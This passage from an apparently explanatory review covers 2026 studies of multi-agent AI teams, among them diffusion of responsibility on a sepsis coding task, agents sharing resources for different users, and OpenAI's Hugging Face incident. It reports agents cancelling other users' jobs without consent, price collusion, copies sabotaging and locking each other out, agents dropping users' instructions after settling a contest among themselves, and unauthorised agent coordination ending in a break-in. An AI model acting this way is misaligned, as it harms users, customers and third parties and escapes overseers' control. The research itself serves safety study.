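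### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues think much of the gap comes from *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of human bystanders. They use it to mean that agents that would prevent a harm on their own fail to prevent it in a team. On the sepsis task, this can happen if no agent runs the finished program on patient data, so none sees that it misses cases. It can also happen if an agent sees the problem but leaves it alone because it is outside its own part of the job.

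An AI model read the transcripts of every run and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were rarer in teams than in single-agent runs.

They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Across all the models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams. The estimated gap fell to 18.4 points among runs that were alike in whether an agent had tested the program, to 16.8 after also accounting for whether an agent had noticed harm, and to 3.9 after also accounting for whether one had tried to fix the harm. Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap.

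That figure should be treated with some caution. Nearly two thirds of the explained part comes from the last step, trying to fix missed cases, which is so close to catching more cases that a strong link is unsurprising. The AI annotator also knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

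Changing the team gives more direct evidence, and Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes:

| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| A reviewer, another coder or the manager must approve each part | Unreliable |
| The same reviews, with instructions to check the safety of the whole system | Unreliable |
| A group chat for all nine agents | Some improvement on sepsis for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
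| Every coder is responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not close the sepsis gap |
| Coders must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not close the sepsis gap |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder becomes the safety lead and may edit any file | Often closed the gap, but not for every model |
| A safety document and a safety lead together | Most reliable |

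Together, the document and the lead brought teams close to the single agent in nearly every case, even in their worst runs. The main exception was Opus 4.6 on the news task, where an 8-point gap remained. A safety reminder alone can't explain the improvement, because Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the teams with a single agent given a similar reminder.

Making one coder responsible worked better than making all of them responsible. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this, though language models may have other reasons for holding back. The safety document seems to work differently. It didn't lead agents to test the program more often or notice more harm, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the work.

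A similar change helped on the consulting tasks. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

### When each user has an agent

All those teams worked for one principal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent, and compared the results with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. The agents had no shared goal, but they drew on a shared resource. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

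- Researchers share an overnight budget for running AI models, which is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share the machines that must test their code before a release deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already fully booked.
- Groups of people order food or book a trip together.

The coordinator did better in every setting. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second.

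| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code release | Value of released changes, compared with the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as getting only a side dish. The coordinator followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

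In delegation games, groups can do worse because each agent pursues its own principal's interests. That happened here too, but many of the losses came from agents doing too little. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%.

Some agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so a developer who measured only the group's total would favour agents that override people's wishes.

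More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could use only the clinic's shared patient notes, but 69.5% when they could also send messages. When several callers each supplied part of a patient's story, some agent usually ended up with all the facts, including for 80% of the patients whom the Opus 5 teams failed. Most of these failures therefore came from not acting on information that an agent already had.

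In the group orders, by contrast, the information often arrived too late. At least 94% of the time, somebody sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order. But agents often ordered without reading their messages, so the request was in that agent's context at the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of cases.

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. On the computing task, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when they were given a lead with instructions to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen did not. At the clinic, new instructions raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. The most important instruction was to offer urgent patients only same-day visits. These teams also beat the coordinators, but the coordinators hadn't received the new instructions.

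Allowing only a lead to place the group order made almost no difference. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 45.5% honoured the request without any change, and 47.4% did with a lead. Blocking the order until the agent had read all its messages raised the share to 73.1%.

Some losses in such settings arise between one agent and its user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees at six offices. After a short chat, an agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its user 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Better single-single alignment, including asking users better questions, would help.

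### When copies compete or conform

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers several settings without a coordinator. In one, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent was serving its owner at the customers' expense, so testing each agent's loyalty to its owner would not have revealed the problem.

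Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their version of the code. That is harmless, but in another run, agents with no other way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests to a shared system, which accepted only 117.

Giving copies of a model different information can help them choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread out well across the available resources. Groups running on a model labelled Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Across all the groups, agents picked the more popular resource about equally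 often in both cases. The shared number therefore presumably pushed whole groups in the same direction. Different numbers also helped Gemini, but not Haiku, whose agents always picked the same resource.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), simulated drivers all received the same forecast about other drivers, and the AI agents tended to react to it in the same way even when their past experiences differed. Average travel time was about 96 minutes when all the drivers were AI agents, compared with 61 to 71 minutes in groups of the same size that included people.

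Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents can combine what their members know. Four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as which of two candidates to hire. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models were right between 17% and 36% of the time. This fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that miscoordination will become rarer as models improve.

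### When copies have conflicting orders

In Anthropic's harshest test, three copies of a model worked on the same server. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Each model was run 120 times, for up to four hours per run. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or without any settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

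A run that ends in a truce can still include conflict. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and only later reversed this and made peace. Capability alone doesn't explain the better endings, since Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

In many truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to decide, as Christiano would expect of aligned agents. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest over which version of the program performed best, and the losing agents gave up their users' instructions. This avoided further damage, but no user had agreed to the contest, so the agents put getting along with each other ahead of obeying their principals.

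### The Hugging Face incident

Agents have also coordinated outside planned experiments on group behaviour. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated without authorisation, and that the safeguards on internal tests had gaps and were weaker than those on public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces the break-in mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI first treated the incident as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

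Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that the agents appeared to have decided on their own that they would reach their goal faster by working together. OpenAI shut down their message board in early July, but the agents built another, and the break-in followed on 9 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports estimates by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised board and roughly 700 took part in the later attack.

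The incident is strong evidence that agents can start working together on a large scale without permission, and resume after their developer intervenes, but it is much weaker evidence that well-behaved agents become dangerous in groups. If OpenAI's conclusion is right, the models were already willing to use forbidden means, and communication let them do so more effectively. The causes are also disputed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), rejects what he takes to be OpenAI's view that the problem is mostly prosaic. Researchers could learn more by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a way to communicate.

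### Why teams behave differently

Missing information was the main reason groups chose the wrong job candidate, and it contributed to the mistakes in group orders. But the clinic's agents often had the facts and still didn't act. On the sepsis task, a document that set out the safety goals for every coder helped much less than appointing a lead.

Acting out a business role could also make a model less scrupulous. Shen and colleagues tried to limit this effect by giving the single agent a list of the same roles and asking it to simulate the discussion. The single agent still behaved better than the team. The breadth of a role seems to matter more. Agents with broad responsibilities raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs such as searching the web or projecting revenue did not. The shape of the organisation made little difference across the 90 consulting teams in the sample, which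 had 3 to 16 agents each.

Training may also teach agents to defer too much to their instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions closely because an agent that takes on work nobody gave it can do harm, but the same habit can lead a coding agent to ignore a fatal fault in another coder's work. Strict adherence to the assigned task fits the failures seen in teams better than deference to *other agents* does. The coder keeps to its own part of the program, and the agent on a shared server keeps trying to finish its rewrite. Deference to other agents could explain why reviewers approved work they should have questioned, but not why agents sabotaged one another on the server or cancelled other users' jobs.

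Shared weights explain why copies make the same choices. They may also help explain why reviews failed, since checkers built on the same model tend to miss the same errors. But they can't be the main cause of the sepsis gap, because the single agent has the same weights as the team and catches more cases.

### Whether these are design faults

Someone who wants to solve single-single alignment first can accept all these results and blame the way the teams were built. In Srinivasan and colleagues' basic team, the coders couldn't talk to one another, the manager couldn't edit the code, and nobody was responsible for the finished program. A human company organised like that would probably fail too. Adding a safety lead restores an agent that, much like the single agent, sees the whole job and can change any part of it. Opus 4.5's results on two tasks and Mythos 5's truces suggest that better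 training might have the same effect without a lead.

This reading is plausible for teams that one developer runs for one principal, but less convincing for agents that belong to different people. Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a lead in a shared workspace that developed without a plan. A lead is also a single point of failure, because the other agents may check even less once somebody else is responsible. Better training has not brought steady improvement either, since Mythos Preview teams did badly on the sepsis task.

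For now, Anthropic does not rely on the agents' alignment alone when it runs large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions. The team had no reason to misbehave for profit, and a program could check every step of the proof. Its success shows that a very large team can do useful work within strict limits, but not how it would handle a conflict between profit and safety.

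Developers still test honesty and refusals mostly with one agent and one user, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. Shen and colleagues recommend also testing each team separately, which takes a lot of computation for large groups. Paliskara and colleagues released 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark, and running each one once with a team of Opus 5 agents that can message one another uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

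Shen et al. and Srinivasan et al. compared a team with a single agent that did the whole job. That comparison doesn't show whether the individual coders are at fault. A more informative test would give a lone agent what one coder gets: one part of the program, the manager's instructions, and evidence that the finished system misses sepsis cases. Researchers could then see whether the agent reports the problem, and whether it still does when it knows eight other agents are on the project.
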